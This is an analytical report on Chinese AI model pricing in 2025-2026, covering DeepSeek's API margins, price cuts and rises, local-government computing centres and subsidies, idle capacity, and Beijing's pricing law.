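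DeepSeek admitted that it had earned less than its theoretical revenue, because V3 was priced lower than R1, only some of the service was paid for, and customers got a discount at night. Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek’s ‘Theoretical’ Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025) praised the company's openness but stressed that the profit was only potential. Still, DeepSeek could have covered its GPU rent by collecting 15.5 per cent of the theoretical revenue, so it had a lot of room for free users and discounts.

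According to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026), adapted from an article in the Chinese outlet LatePost, Liang Wenfeng told investors in May 2026 that his pricing rule was for the API business to earn back the cost of its equipment within ten months. He considered this a good enough return and saw no need to raise prices to maximize revenue or profit.

The rule implies a gross margin. Suppose the equipment costs *C* and lasts for about five years, or 60 months. To earn back *C* in ten months, DeepSeek needs revenue of *C*/10 a month. Spread over the equipment's life, the cost is *C*/60 a month. The share of revenue left is

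1 − (*C*/60) ÷ (*C*/10) = 1 − 10/60 = 83.3 per cent.

The equipment brings in six times its price in revenue over its life, which implies a margin of about 83 per cent if equipment is the only cost. This is close to DeepSeek's reported API margin of 82.9 per cent in the first seven months of 2026, a figure that The Information, an American technology news site, attributed to people with knowledge of the accounts.

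The match may be partly luck, because the calculation counts only the equipment and ignores electricity, networks and maintenance. If these took a tenth of revenue and DeepSeek still recovered its equipment costs in ten months, the margin would be 75 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the equipment lasts five years, but AI chips can go out of date quickly. If DeepSeek had to replace them after three years, the equipment-only calculation would give a margin of 72 per cent. In each case, the API's revenue would be well above its running cost.

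DeepSeek's overall gross margin over the same seven months was lower, at 44.6 per cent, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸算力助攻AI獲利爆發 德銀估推理API毛利率高達80%*, which also cites The Information. If nearly all the revenue came from the API, then of every 100 yuan of revenue, about 17 went on serving paying customers and another 38 on something else, presumably the free chatbot. API customers therefore seem to be paying for the great deal that DeepSeek gives away.

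More recent figures also suggest high margins. In October 2026 DeepSeek published its software for running V4.1 Flash and reported that the system earned $38 per chip-hour at off-peak prices. An investor on X compared this with chip costs of $1.50 to $6 an hour and calculated a margin of 84 to 96 per cent. But 龙, in *DeepSeek开源推理框架，社媒测算推理毛利率或超95%*, points out that the real margin also depends on the costs of power, networking and cache storage. The $38 is calculated from list prices and traffic, and DeepSeek has not said how much of that traffic customers paid for.

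Deutsche Bank made a similar estimate after DeepSeek published results for Huawei chips in December. It put the API margin on the Ascend 950DT at about 80 per cent, but warned that DeepSeek may buy the chips more cheaply than its rivals, who shouldn't expect the same return.

None of these margins includes research or salaries, so they can't show whether DeepSeek makes a profit overall. But they contradict the narrower claim that it sells tokens for less than they cost. It appears to have cut its prices because its costs had fallen, and then to have charged less than it could have.

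### Zhipu, MiniMax and the cost of research

Zhipu lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million, according to 虎嗅网's *“稀缺性溢价”消失，智谱能重返万亿市值吗？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site. Its gross margin fell from 56.3 per cent to 41.0 per cent but stayed positive, so the company as a whole was not selling below the direct cost of its services.

Low prices explain little of Zhipu's loss. Its gross margin was 41 per cent, so it spent about 427 million yuan on serving customers. If serving them had cost nothing, it would still have lost almost 4.3 billion yuan. Most of its spending went on developing new models, as in the first half of that year.

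Zhipu's API business may have been less profitable than the company as a whole. Almost three-quarters of Zhipu's 2025 revenue came from installing models on customers' own machines, where answering questions doesn't use Zhipu's chips. If the installations earned a margin of 56 per cent, about what the whole company had earned a year earlier, the rest of the business made no gross profit. Zhipu may have been selling tokens at around cost after its May 2024 price cut.

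Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, told investors that its API prices rose 83 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 while usage more than quadrupled, The Business Times reported in *The AI token takeover in China*. Deutsche Bank put Zhipu's margin on running its models at around 30 per cent by the end of the year. Zhipu's 2024 price cut looks defensive, since the company raised prices once its customers were willing to pay.

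MiniMax is the most likely case of a company buying market share. In the first half of 2026 its gross margin was 17.9 per cent and it spent two and a half times its revenue on research, according to 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). Yet in June it halved the price of its new M3 models. If a model earns a margin of 30 per cent, which is Deutsche Bank's estimate for MiniMax, a service that sold for 100 yuan costs 70 to provide and would now sell for 50. MiniMax must either have set M3's original price unusually high or have accepted a loss on it, at least for a while.

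Open models make it harder for these companies to recover their costs. The American research firm Rhodium found that outside cloud companies, which did not pay to train the models, usually pay the developer nothing when they host a Chinese open model, according to 虎嗅网's summary of its September report. Moonshot is asking for 30 per cent of sales of its models by these hosts. Rhodium put the combined annual revenue of the main Chinese model businesses at about $10.7 billion, roughly a sixth of Anthropic's.

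### Cuts and rises in 2026

For most of 2026, headlines alternated between reports of a price war and reports of price rises, and both were accurate. DeepSeek launched V4-Pro in April at $3.48 per million output tokens, against $30 for OpenAI's competing model and $25 for Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). DeepSeek cut the price by three-quarters within weeks. The Decoder's *Deepseek makes its 75 percent discount permanent* and Jiang (2026), in *AI for less*, cover the cuts of May and June. The table gives prices per million output tokens, with dollar prices converted at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

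| Date (2026) | Company and model | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | Zhipu, API prices | up 83 per cent on the previous quarter | The Business Times |
| March | Tencent Cloud, core models | up more than 430 per cent | The Business Times |
| Late May | DeepSeek, V4-Pro | from about 24 yuan to about 6 | The Decoder |
| Late May | Xiaomi, MiMo-V2.5 | down by up to 99 per cent | Zhou |
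| June | MiniMax, M3 | halved | Jiang |
| June | Tencent, Hy-MT2-Pro | down nearly 70 per cent | Jiang |
| June | Tencent Cloud, DeepSeek-V4 models | down by up to 97.5 per cent | Zhou |
| 23 June | ByteDance, Doubao 2.1 | twice the price of the previous version | The Business Times |

DeepSeek's May price cut casts doubt on the claim that its prices simply follow its costs. When V4-Pro came out, the company said that it was short of high-end computing power and expected to lower the price considerably once Huawei's new Ascend 950 systems shipped in the second half of the year, according to 聯合新聞網's *價格屠夫…DeepSeek新模型上秀 定價僅OpenAI產品百分之一*. It cut the price by 75 per cent a month later, before those systems were due. Its costs are very unlikely to have fallen that much in a month. DeepSeek may have launched at a price with a wide margin to limit demand while chips were scarce. The high API margin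 that The Information reported covers two months after the cut, so a loss on V4-Pro is unlikely.

The largest percentage cuts also need care, because they may apply only to cached input. 聯合新聞網 gave V4-Pro's launch price for input as 1 yuan, which was probably the price for cached input only. By the end of May, DeepSeek was charging $0.003625 for cached input, or about 0.025 yuan, a fall of 97.5 per cent. Tencent Cloud advertised the same figure as its largest reduction when it cut the prices of the DeepSeek models it hosts. Prices for uncached input and output fell by only 75 per cent.

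Xiaomi's 99 per cent cut may have a similar explanation, as it too was a maximum. Zhou counts Xiaomi and DeepSeek among the few companies that set prices from their costs, but a company already pricing that way could not normally cut its prices by 99 per cent. If the cut applied to more than cached input, Xiaomi was probably using money from its phone business to fund it.

Other companies cut the prices of some models while raising those of others. In June ByteDance offered Seedance 2.0 Mini, a smaller version of its video generator, at half the price of the standard model. Eight days later it doubled the price of Doubao. Alibaba raised some of its computing and storage prices in the spring, then halved the price of its newest Qwen model for a summer sale. Jiang's analysts attributed price cuts to falling costs and a race for market share among models of similar quality. The Business Times,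 drawing on the Chinese magazine Caixin, described companies as torn between raising prices to ration scarce chips and cutting them to win customers.

Chips were scarce because people had begun using models in ways that consumed more tokens. The technology chief of the computing company Infinigence AI told Caixin that a typical chatbot exchange had once involved a few hundred Chinese characters. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, raised this to about 10,000 tokens, and in 2026 the average passed 50,000. Some memory chips more than doubled in price. By June, ByteDance's Doubao model was processing more than 180 trillion tokens a day.

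#### The average price

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, published the best overall measure of prices in October. It monitored companies' public APIs between January and August 2026 and converted their prices to a common basis. The average Chinese price was 13.46 yuan, compared with 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025, according to IT之家's *中国信通院：6 月国内词元日均消耗量约 500 万亿* (2026). Daily use reached about 500 trillion tokens in June, nearly four times as much as in December.

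The average price can double without any company raising the price of a model, if customers switch to more expensive models. In a hypothetical market, a light model costs 2 yuan and a flagship costs 20, and customers buy 80 per cent of their tokens from the light model. The average price is 5.60 yuan. If customers then buy 60 per cent of their tokens from the flagship, the average rises to 12.80 yuan, or to 12.40 if the light model's price also halves. A shift like this would reconcile the Academy's average with the cuts of May and June.

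聯合新聞網's *大陸AI大模型服務 揮別價格戰* (2026) gives much the same reason for the rise. Businesses wanted flagship models that can reason and handle long documents, and these use several times as many high-end chips as light models. It rules out higher industry costs as the cause, but that is hard to accept in full when memory prices were doubling. A research manager at IDC China told Caixin that cloud companies were adjusting their prices because of shortages. Either way, prices rose because there were too few chips to meet demand. More than a dozen developers were still competing at the time, so the rises don't look like the second stage of a predatory price war, when a company that has driven out its rivals charges what it likes.

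#### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's August notice

Moonshot deliberately set a high price for Kimi K3, releasing it in July at $15 per million output tokens, compared with $4 for its earlier model in April. According to Zhou, most Chinese companies check a model's running cost and test it with customers, then choose the price band they want it in. Moonshot wanted to position K3 near the best American models.

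K3 was also expensive to run. It activates about 104 billion parameters per token, more than twice as many as V4-Pro. A distributor of Nvidia chips tested it on a server with eight B300s, which handled about 4.05 million input tokens and as many output tokens an hour. At a retail rent of $8.99 per chip-hour, a million of each costs about $17.70. Moonshot charges $18 for the same amount, $3 for the input and $15 for the output. Its own costs are surely lower, since it doesn't pay retail rent and can reuse cached input. But prestige was probably not the only reason Moonshot charged 50 times as much as DeepSeek did for V4-Flash.

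K3 may still be better value than its token price suggests, because models differ in how many tokens they use on a task. Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek's new AI model is the cheapest of well-known models to run* (2026) reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis put the cost per benchmark test at 3 cents for V4-Flash, 86 cents for K3 and $1.86 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 therefore costs 29 times as much as V4-Flash per test, compared with 54 times as much per output token. K3 also scored 57 on the firm's index of ability, against 50 for V4-Flash.

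Reports about DeepSeek's pricing in August seem to contradict one another. 張, relaying a Bloomberg report in *中美AI競賽｜DeepSeek一改中企做法 大加服務費 為巨額投資舖路*, writes that the company warned users on 6 August of a significant price rise without saying how large it would be. Zhou describes the August change as peak and off-peak pricing, with off-peak calls costing half as much.

Both are right, because the off-peak price was half of a higher one. V4-Flash had cost $0.28 per million output tokens at any hour. Its successor, V4.1 Flash, arrived in September with another round of cuts but still cost $0.60 off-peak and $1.20 at peak. New input cost about the same as before during off-peak hours and twice as much at peak. DeepSeek now charges 8 yuan per million output tokens at peak, four times what it charged for V2 in May 2024, though for a far better model.

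Bloomberg linked the rise to DeepSeek's need to fund a huge data centre it plans to build in Inner Mongolia. The lower off-peak price is meant to earn something from machines that would otherwise stand idle.

DeepSeek was still short of chips in November. It cut the maximum input for its free chatbot to about 40,000 characters, set daily limits and stopped users from resuming conversations that had been inactive for a week, according to 聯合新聞網's *一句「你好」值0.00258元 DeepSeek App可查token消耗帳單*. Its Android app began showing users what each exchange would cost at API prices, about 0.0005 yuan for a greeting, though it still charged them nothing. DeepSeek was probably not putting market share above all else, since it was restricting use and seemed to be preparing users to pay.

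It is too early to say that price-cutting has ended, since so many developers remain and all of them can copy a cheaper way of running a model once somebody publishes it. Some observers thought the price war was over by November, when TMTPost's *价格战在中国大模型行业结束了，但成本战才刚开始* (2026) argued that companies were now competing to lower their costs, through engineering that reduces what customers actually spend. Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro in October at about half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026).

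### Did the state pay for the cuts?

Some people suspect subsidies because Chinese models cost so much less than foreign ones. The Academy put the average price of typical foreign models released in 2026 at 117.8 yuan, almost nine times the Chinese figure. Rhodium found a similar gap when it compared costs by task. Most leading Chinese models cost between $0.04 and $0.50 for a standard task, while the most powerful version of Claude cost between $2 and $4.

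But a large gap in prices can reflect a much smaller gap in costs. The investor who estimated DeepSeek's margins guessed that OpenAI and Anthropic have margins of about 95 per cent on their main models. If so, a foreign price of 117.8 yuan would imply a cost of about 6 yuan. At DeepSeek's reported margin, a Chinese price of 13.46 yuan would imply a cost of about 2.30 yuan. The foreign price would then be about nine times the Chinese one, but the foreign cost would be less than three times as high, a difference that smaller active models and weaker performance could plausibly explain. The 95 per cent figure is only a guess from social media, and most Chinese developers have lower margins than DeepSeek, so the calculation shows only that such a price gap is possible without a subsidy.

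The companies' finances suggest that the price cuts did not depend on state investment. DeepSeek was still funded by its founder's hedge fund when it set V2's price in 2024. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) lists a May 2026 report that the state's semiconductor fund was negotiating to lead DeepSeek's first funding round. That round closed in June with a small share of government-backed money, after V4-Pro's price had already come down. ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu could pay for their 2024 cuts from their other businesses.

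Zhipu is the developer most likely to have had indirect state support. The 1 billion yuan it received from Shanghai in July 2025 was about a fifth of its loss that year. If the cities that own shares in Zhipu accepted a lower return than private investors would have, they in effect subsidised its losses. But most of those losses came from research, and Zhipu raised its API prices by 83 per cent a few months after receiving the money. The state's money seems to have helped Zhipu train models more than sell them cheaply.

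Compute vouchers lower the customer's bill but not the supplier's list price. They also encourage customers to rent more computing power, which tends to push prices up when chips are short. Officials who wanted cheaper AI would have done better to add computing power, and many cities believed they were doing so.

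## Local governments: copied projects, idle computing centres and subsidies

Chinese cities and provinces have built computing centres, reimbursed companies for renting AI chips and bought shares in model developers. Much of this spending looks similar from place to place. Local officials may simply have been following instructions, since Beijing had asked every province to develop AI. They may also have worked against a national plan by spreading money and chips over many small projects when the country needed a few large ones.

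### What a city can offer

A computing centre is the most expensive thing a city can offer. The city or a state-owned company pays for the building, power supply and servers, then rents out chip time to companies, universities and public bodies. The national planning commission encouraged this early by adding AI computing centres to its list of "new infrastructure" in 2020, according to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025). That December the State Information Center (2020), a government research body, defined them as public facilities that would help AI companies cluster. Inspur, which sells AI servers, hosts the document on its website.

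Compute vouchers subsidise the customer instead, typically covering 30 to 60 per cent of the rental bill up to a cap. Most are worth $140,000 to $200,000, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas*, but Zhejiang province has offered up to 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. Since 2024 many cities have also issued model vouchers, which pay part of the cost of using a finished model through an API or licensing it. Only models registered with the Cyberspace Administration qualify.

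Cities also run investment funds and pay cash rewards. According to Gregory and Hammond in American Affairs, Hangzhou gives 1 million yuan to a developer that makes its model open and 5 million yuan for products used in manufacturing and heavy industry. The city is also setting up a state fund of $13 billion, more than the $8.2 billion that the central government put into its national AI fund. Zhuhai, one of the cities that invested in Zhipu, offers young graduates a free flat for a year, then two years of reduced rent.

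The rates vary enough between cities to matter to a start-up. Suppose one rents 100 chips for 60 days, or 144,000 chip-hours, to adapt an open model to hospital records. At 14 yuan per chip-hour, roughly the $2 that DeepSeek assumed for its Nvidia chips, the rental would cost just over 2 million yuan. The table applies each city's rate, as Gregory and Hammond report it, to that bill.

| City | Share the city pays | City pays (million yuan) | Start-up pays (million yuan) |
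|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, foreign chips | 30% | 0.60 | 1.41 |
| Beijing, Chinese chips | 40% | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| Hangzhou | up to 60% | 1.21 | 0.81 |
| Shanghai, training costs | 80% | 1.61 | 0.40 |

These are the most the start-up could receive. If its voucher were worth only the usual $200,000, or about 1.4 million yuan, it would not get Shanghai's full 80 per cent. Still, a company choosing between Beijing and Hangzhou could save 400,000 yuan or more on one small project. A move for that reason shifts a taxpayer from Beijing to Hangzhou but gives the country no more AI.

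The Beijing city government's higher subsidy rate for Chinese chips has a different purpose. A start-up there pays 60 per cent of the bill for Chinese chips and 70 per cent for foreign ones, so Chinese chips are cheaper unless their full price for the same work is more than a sixth higher. The city is using its own money to reduce dependence on Nvidia, which the central government plainly wants.

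Vouchers cover little of the cost of training the largest models. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 54 days, according to the Academy. At 14 yuan per chip per hour, that would cost about 290 million yuan, and Zhejiang's largest voucher would cover less than 3 per cent of it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute likewise concludes that vouchers can pay for training small specialised models, or for running models at a start-up, but not for training large general ones. Vouchers suit a government that wants hospitals and factories to try AI, but a government that wanted to speed up AGI research would be unlikely to choose them.

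Model vouchers subsidise customers' token purchases, but their known budgets are too small to amount to a hidden subsidy for the price war. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 50 million yuan a year for compute vouchers and 20 million for model vouchers, according to an admiring newspaper article by 廉 (2026). At the average Chinese price of 13.46 yuan per million tokens, 20 million yuan buys about 1.5 trillion tokens, the amount China used roughly every four minutes in June 2026. A hundred cities with the same budget could together pay for about seven hours of national use a year.

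Hangzhou may be spending far more. Gregory and Hammond put its voucher programme at 10 billion yuan over four years. That would fund more than 300 vouchers a year at 8 million yuan each, which is surprisingly many for one city, so the total may include other kinds of support.

### City money in rival developers

Local governments have also invested directly in the companies that compete on price. Zhipu is based in Beijing, but state investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu had already bought into it when two Shanghai state investors added 1 billion yuan in July 2025. Shanghai's city and district governments also have funds invested in StepFun, a Zhipu competitor based in the city. Hangzhou is home to two other competitors, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

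These investments don't fit the usual picture of each province backing its own favourite, because four cities are pooling their resources, whatever their reasons, in a company from a fifth. Shanghai, however, has helped fund two teams that train similar general-purpose models. That may be a sensible bet for Shanghai, which gains if either succeeds. For the country, the second team's value depends on how much its work differs from the first team's, as in Nelson's account of the Air Force's prototypes.

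If the central government had wanted fewer developers, these holdings would have given it some influence. It could have told Shanghai to press the two companies to merge or divide the work. Both still train general models. However, a minority shareholder has limited influence, and Shanghai's 1 billion yuan was less than a tenth of what Zhipu had raised by then. The cities may also have reasons to keep their companies going, since a city that has bought shares in a developer loses money and some face if the developer closes.

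### The same plans in every province

China Electronics News (2024) listed the computing plans that several provincial governments included in their annual work reports for that year. Guizhou wanted 200,000 AI chips and a place among the regions with the most computing power in the country. Anhui aimed for 12,000 petaflops of AI computing, roughly the capacity of 12,000 H100s on the usual measure. Shandong planned at least 25 top-rated data centres. Tianjin promised to expand its AI computing industry, and Sichuan promised a province-wide platform for sharing computing power.

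The central government had invited much of this. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* had set national targets for 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the planning commission encouraged compute vouchers in December 2023. A provincial governor who promised more chips two months later was doing what the ministries had asked of the whole country, but nobody had specified how much computing power one province needed.

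But some provinces went beyond what Beijing had assigned them. Shaanxi was not chosen as a hub for Eastern Data, Western Computing, the national programme that sends computing work to the west. It still built 22 large data centres and three industrial parks with public subsidies, hoping to become a hub later, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*. Because Shaanxi was competing for a place in the central plan, it is hard to say whether this building went against the plan.

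There is no agreed count of the centres, partly because the counts cover different things. According to Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024), the government planned 50 AI computing centres by 2025, and by one estimate 70 new ones were under construction in September 2024. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) cites the government-backed consultancy CCID's figure of more than 250 built or under construction in June 2024. The Strategist counts 633 large data centres in operation by 2024, but some of these may do ordinary computing and have few AI chips. Many of the AI centres were far from the cities where AI companies work.

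The size of the centres may matter more than their number. According to the Academy, training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes a cluster of about 10,000 advanced chips that can work together. Centres of around 100 petaflops can adapt smaller models or run finished ones. Guizhou expects 190,000 petaflops in 2026, spread over more than fifty data centres. Gregory and Hammond equate this to 47,000 H100s, or fewer than 1,000 per centre, using a generous measure of each chip's speed. The usual measure gives four times as many chips, but still fewer than 4,000 per centre on average. Some centres must be larger than that, but a province can have a great deal of computing power on paper and few centres large enough to train a leading model.

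### Why chips stood idle

Many of the new centres opened just as their expected customers lost interest. Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* dates the building boom to just before DeepSeek's arrival. During the hundred-model war, a city could reasonably expect companies to rent chips for training. Once a company could download a strong open model, it had much less reason to train its own. It might still rent chips, but to adapt the model or answer customers' questions.

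Training jobs run for weeks, so customers can use a distant site if its chips are fast and well connected to one another. When a model answers questions, people are waiting, so the centre has to respond quickly at any hour, and its chips need plenty of memory and bandwidth. Many local centres had bought hardware without hiring people who could run such a service. The Academy says the industry had put construction ahead of operation, and is now moving from building centres to create demand towards basing construction on demand.

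Distance is part of the problem, though perhaps less than some critics think. The Strategist reports that remote areas lacked the fibre-optic cables to move large volumes of data, so eastern data stayed in the east. But the Academy says that data can now travel between the national hubs in about 20 milliseconds, and that live chat services need a response within about 50. That leaves little margin, but a well-connected western hub could probably serve a chatbot in Shanghai. This would be harder for a centre outside the hubs, with slow or expensive connections.

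The chips also differ. Chinese-made AI chips rose from 15 per cent of the market in 2023 to 30 per cent in 2024, and software written for Nvidia's chips has to be adapted before it runs on them. Mixing chips in one cluster can also slow training, because faster chips usually have to wait for slower ones to finish each step. China Mobile's Shandong branch runs models on a pool of 1,024 chips, 720 from one generation of a Chinese product line and 304 from another, with special software to manage them together. In April 2026 the Academy's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) still named incompatible chips in different places, network bottlenecks and mismatched supply and demand as growing constraints on the industry.

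#### What "utilisation" measures

The low utilisation rates in press reports are hard to compare. An official glossary on the Beijing city government's website defines a data centre's utilisation as the number of racks in use divided by the total number of racks. On that definition, a rack whose chips are idle half the day may count as fully used. Training jobs also use only part of the speed of the chips they occupy, and the Academy considers 40 to 50 per cent of the theoretical maximum a good result.

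A centre might have 60 per cent of its racks in use, with the chips in those racks busy half the time and reaching 45 per cent of their top speed when busy. It would then perform 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45, or 13.5 per cent, of the calculations its chips could in theory perform. The operator could accurately report 60 per cent utilisation to the planning commission, while a critic could accurately report 13.5 per cent to a newspaper.

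The government's target is also unclear in translation. The Strategist says every data centre should reach a utilisation rate of at least 60 per cent, whereas Sixth Tone says the goal is to have at least 60 per cent of the country's data centres online by the end of the year. The Strategist reports utilisation of only 20 to 30 per cent at some western centres but doesn't define the rate. Even so, the Academy, a state research institute with no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, also finds that use varies widely and that centres led by local governments or state-owned investors need to do better.

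Some local centres are busy. Ningbo's has been more than 80 per cent used since it opened in January 2023, according to the Academy. The small mountain city of Lichuan, in Hubei, installed DeepSeek's models and one from the Chinese company iFlytek in February 2025, and its centre was more than 80 per cent used within three months. Lichuan's success suggests that a centre can do well by offering finished models to local schools, clinics and government offices. But the Academy chose it as an exemplary case, so it is unlikely to be typical.

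The city platform in Wuxi, near Shanghai, combines 3,555 petaflops from 20 centres, an average of 178 petaflops each. It had served 17 companies by the time the Academy wrote about it in late 2025. The centres presumably have other customers who rent from them directly, but a shared platform with more suppliers than buyers has not solved the problem of keeping the chips busy.

#### The shortage of 2026

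Demand then rose. National token use nearly quadrupled between December 2025 and June 2026, cloud companies raised their prices, and DeepSeek was still rationing its free chatbot in November. At least some of the idle centres probably benefited. The Academy thinks small centres can run models, and DeepSeek and others had published models that anybody could install.

The evidence for 2026 is indirect, though, and a shortage in one place does not prove that machines elsewhere are in use. DeepSeek's low costs depend on large groups of linked chips and heavy traffic, so a few hundred older chips in an inland city, from a maker whose software DeepSeek doesn't use, would help little. The Academy's complaint about mismatched supply and demand dates from April, when token use was already climbing steeply. China could therefore be short of good chips while having too many unsuitable ones.

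Construction has not stopped either. China had 10.85 million standard racks in use in June 2025, according to the Academy, and more than 13.73 million at the end of the year, according to CCPIT, the national trade-promotion body. If the two figures use the same definition, capacity grew by about 27 per cent in six months. GMT8 Press' *Explosive Token Growth Signals New Stage for China's AI* reports that the volume of data used for training and running AI models grew by 43 per cent in 2025. The two growth rates are not directly comparable, because the racks hold all kinds of servers, not only those used for AI. Still, overbuilding in 2024 evidently did not deter investors for long.

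Assessments of Guizhou differ. Gregory and Hammond call it a success of specialisation and note that demand for the data centres in its main development zone rose by over 517 per cent in a year. The Strategist calls it the plainest case of overinvestment, because the province has not made a profit on its data centres despite large subsidies. Both can be true, since demand can grow fast from a small base while the operators still lose money. The Strategist also cites Guizhou's rank of 22nd among China's regions by the size of its economy, but this is weak evidence because the province was poor long before it had data centres.

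### Xi's question

At the Central Urban Work Conference in July 2025, the Party's first in ten years, Xi asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. According to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025), the People's Daily put his words on its front page that Thursday. He also warned officials against making reckless decisions and leaving before the debts came to light.

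The rest of Xi's speech helps to explain his question. The text, published in *Qiushi* the following January (2026), describes ageing populations and the end of "land finance", in which cities raised money by selling land rights. Xi told cities to build on their own strengths, avoid competing to do the same things, and not rush for quick success. *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today, connects his question with falling prices at home, trade tensions abroad, and overcapacity that delays the closure or merger of weak companies.

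Xi was warning about local debt and waste, and AI was one of several examples. In the same speech he asked cities to strengthen basic research, core technologies and new industries, each according to its circumstances, so he wasn't telling the provinces to stop investing in technology. He also didn't suggest that they were holding up AGI by spreading chips too thinly, which would have been a natural complaint from a leader in a hurry to build it.

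The remark is hard to reconcile with the view that the copying was part of the plan. Blaming local officials alone is also hard to justify, because Beijing's own rules rewarded them for copying. For example, a province must usually put up its own money to get national funds. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI project costs 200 million yuan and the national fund will pay half. The province expects 120 million yuan of benefit in jobs, taxes and prestige. After paying its half, it gains 20 million, so it makes sense for the province to go ahead. But the country spends 200 million to get 120 million and loses 80 million. If thirty provinces make the same calculation, the country loses 2.4 billion yuan.

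The projects may be worth even less than the provinces expected. If all thirty build computing centres, they compete for the same customers, and the 120 million yuan that each hoped for may shrink to 60 million. By then they have already paid for the centres. A governor who doesn't build one loses the national funds and has less to show when the Party considers promotions.

So central policy probably led to the copying, though that was not its aim. Beijing set targets and offered money, but did not decide who should build what. The Academy's *算力经济发展研究报告* (2025) makes nearly the same point when it lists incomplete top-level design among the obstacles to China's computing industry. Eastern Data, Western Computing was an attempt to divide the work between regions, but even that programme tempted Shaanxi to build for a role it had not been given.

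Beijing's later conduct is the best test of whether it wanted the copying, and the record is mixed. The month after Xi's remark, the State Council called for better national coordination of computing power and a closer match between supply and demand. Beijing also restated its 60 per cent floor and said that cities whose data centres were less than half used should build no new large ones. These measures will matter if officials enforce them. But in November 2025 Beijing began cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips. A simpler explanation than weak demand, which The Strategist infers from the discount, is that Chinese chips use more power for the same work and Beijing wants companies to buy them anyway. The discount also makes it cheaper to keep a poorly used centre open.

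Local governments did not noticeably change course. By June 2026 Hohhot had added model vouchers and a 3 billion yuan technology fund to its compute vouchers, much the same tools that coastal cities use. Jiujiang, in Jiangxi province, had made AI a core industry in its plan for 2026 to 2028. 张 and 徐 (2026) report that the city offered subsidies for computing and electricity and had paid out 1.085 billion yuan from a 2 billion yuan fund, mainly for power and computing infrastructure. Jiujiang's officials could answer that they were doing as Xi asked and building on a local strength, since the city has plentiful, reliable electricity. Officials in Hohhot and Guizhou can make the same claim.

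## Has Beijing tolerated the rivalry or tried to stop it

Xi complained about provinces copying one another but did not mention companies cutting prices, so his complaint does not settle whether Beijing tolerated the price war. Beijing tolerated it if the authorities knew about it, could have stopped it, and chose not to. The choice is the hardest of these to establish, because a decision to leave something alone looks much like an oversight from outside. The best evidence is how the same officials treated price wars in other industries during the same months.

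### What officials knew

Officials almost certainly knew about the price cuts, which companies advertised and state newspapers covered. Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) listed cuts by ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek and Xiaomi and attributed them to technical progress as well as competition. According to 聯合新聞網, a laboratory of the industry ministry helped produce the October survey that found the average token price had nearly doubled. The survey's data began in January 2026, so at least one body under the ministry was measuring prices by then.

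It is less clear that officials knew what the tokens cost to produce, which is what matters in law. An industry insider told Global Times that DeepSeek's price was approaching the cost of the electricity needed to generate the tokens. If so, DeepSeek was recovering almost none of the cost of its chips and was selling below cost on any sensible definition. The claim is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's reported API margin of more than 80 per cent, and the insider may have meant only the very low price of cached input. Still, a Party-owned newspaper printed what amounted to an accusation of dumping in an article praising the technology, which is fairly good evidence that nobody at the paper thought cheap tokens were a problem.

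### What the law allows

China's Price Law already forbids dumping. An expert quoted in China Daily's *Pricing law overhaul to ensure fair competition* (2025) says the offence has two parts, selling below cost and doing so to drive out rivals or monopolise the market. Baidu's giveaway of Ernie models in May 2024 would meet the first part. The second would be harder to show, because Baidu could reply that it wanted cloud customers, and more than a dozen developers were still competing two years later.

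In July 2025 the government published a draft amendment that brings in services and platforms. The expert thought this would close gaps in the law, which suggests the current version covers services less securely than goods. *China to strengthen pricing law amid crackdown on unfair competition* (Zhang, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the market regulator was still revising the law to prevent "bottomless price wars". In September Shu Wei, a vice-minister at the regulator, promised to speed up the work during the current five-year plan, which runs to 2030. According to Global Times' *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition*, officials had yet to draft separate rules against unreasonably low prices.

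The revised anti-unfair-competition law took effect on 15 October 2025. Its best-known clause on involution forbids platforms to force merchants to sell below cost, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01. ByteDance doesn't force anyone when it cuts the price of its own model, but the clause could matter if a cloud company made a developer sell its model at a loss. In June 2026 Tencent Cloud halved the price of MiniMax's M3 on its marketplace, TokenHub, but MiniMax also halved M3's price that month, so there is no sign that Tencent forced the cut.

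The market regulator's antitrust guidelines for platforms, issued in February 2026, list below-cost selling among eight risks, according to Caixin Global's *China Takes Aim at Online Platforms’ Monopolistic Practices* (2026). The guidelines fit model developers badly. The published text defines a platform as a business through which two or more interdependent groups deal with one another under its rules, as restaurants and diners do on a food-delivery app. DeepSeek has only customers when it sells its own tokens through an API, though TokenHub comes closer to being a platform. The guidelines also interpret the Anti-Monopoly Law, which bans below-cost sales only by companies with a dominant position, and no seller of tokens clearly has one.

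#### The September 2026 cost method

Regulators had long lacked a way to calculate cost. In October 2025 the planning commission and the market regulator asked industry associations to survey average costs, and promised inspections, warnings and unspecified penalties. In *Regulators to probe underpricing* (2025), Trivium China called the move controversial and said it might not improve the market.

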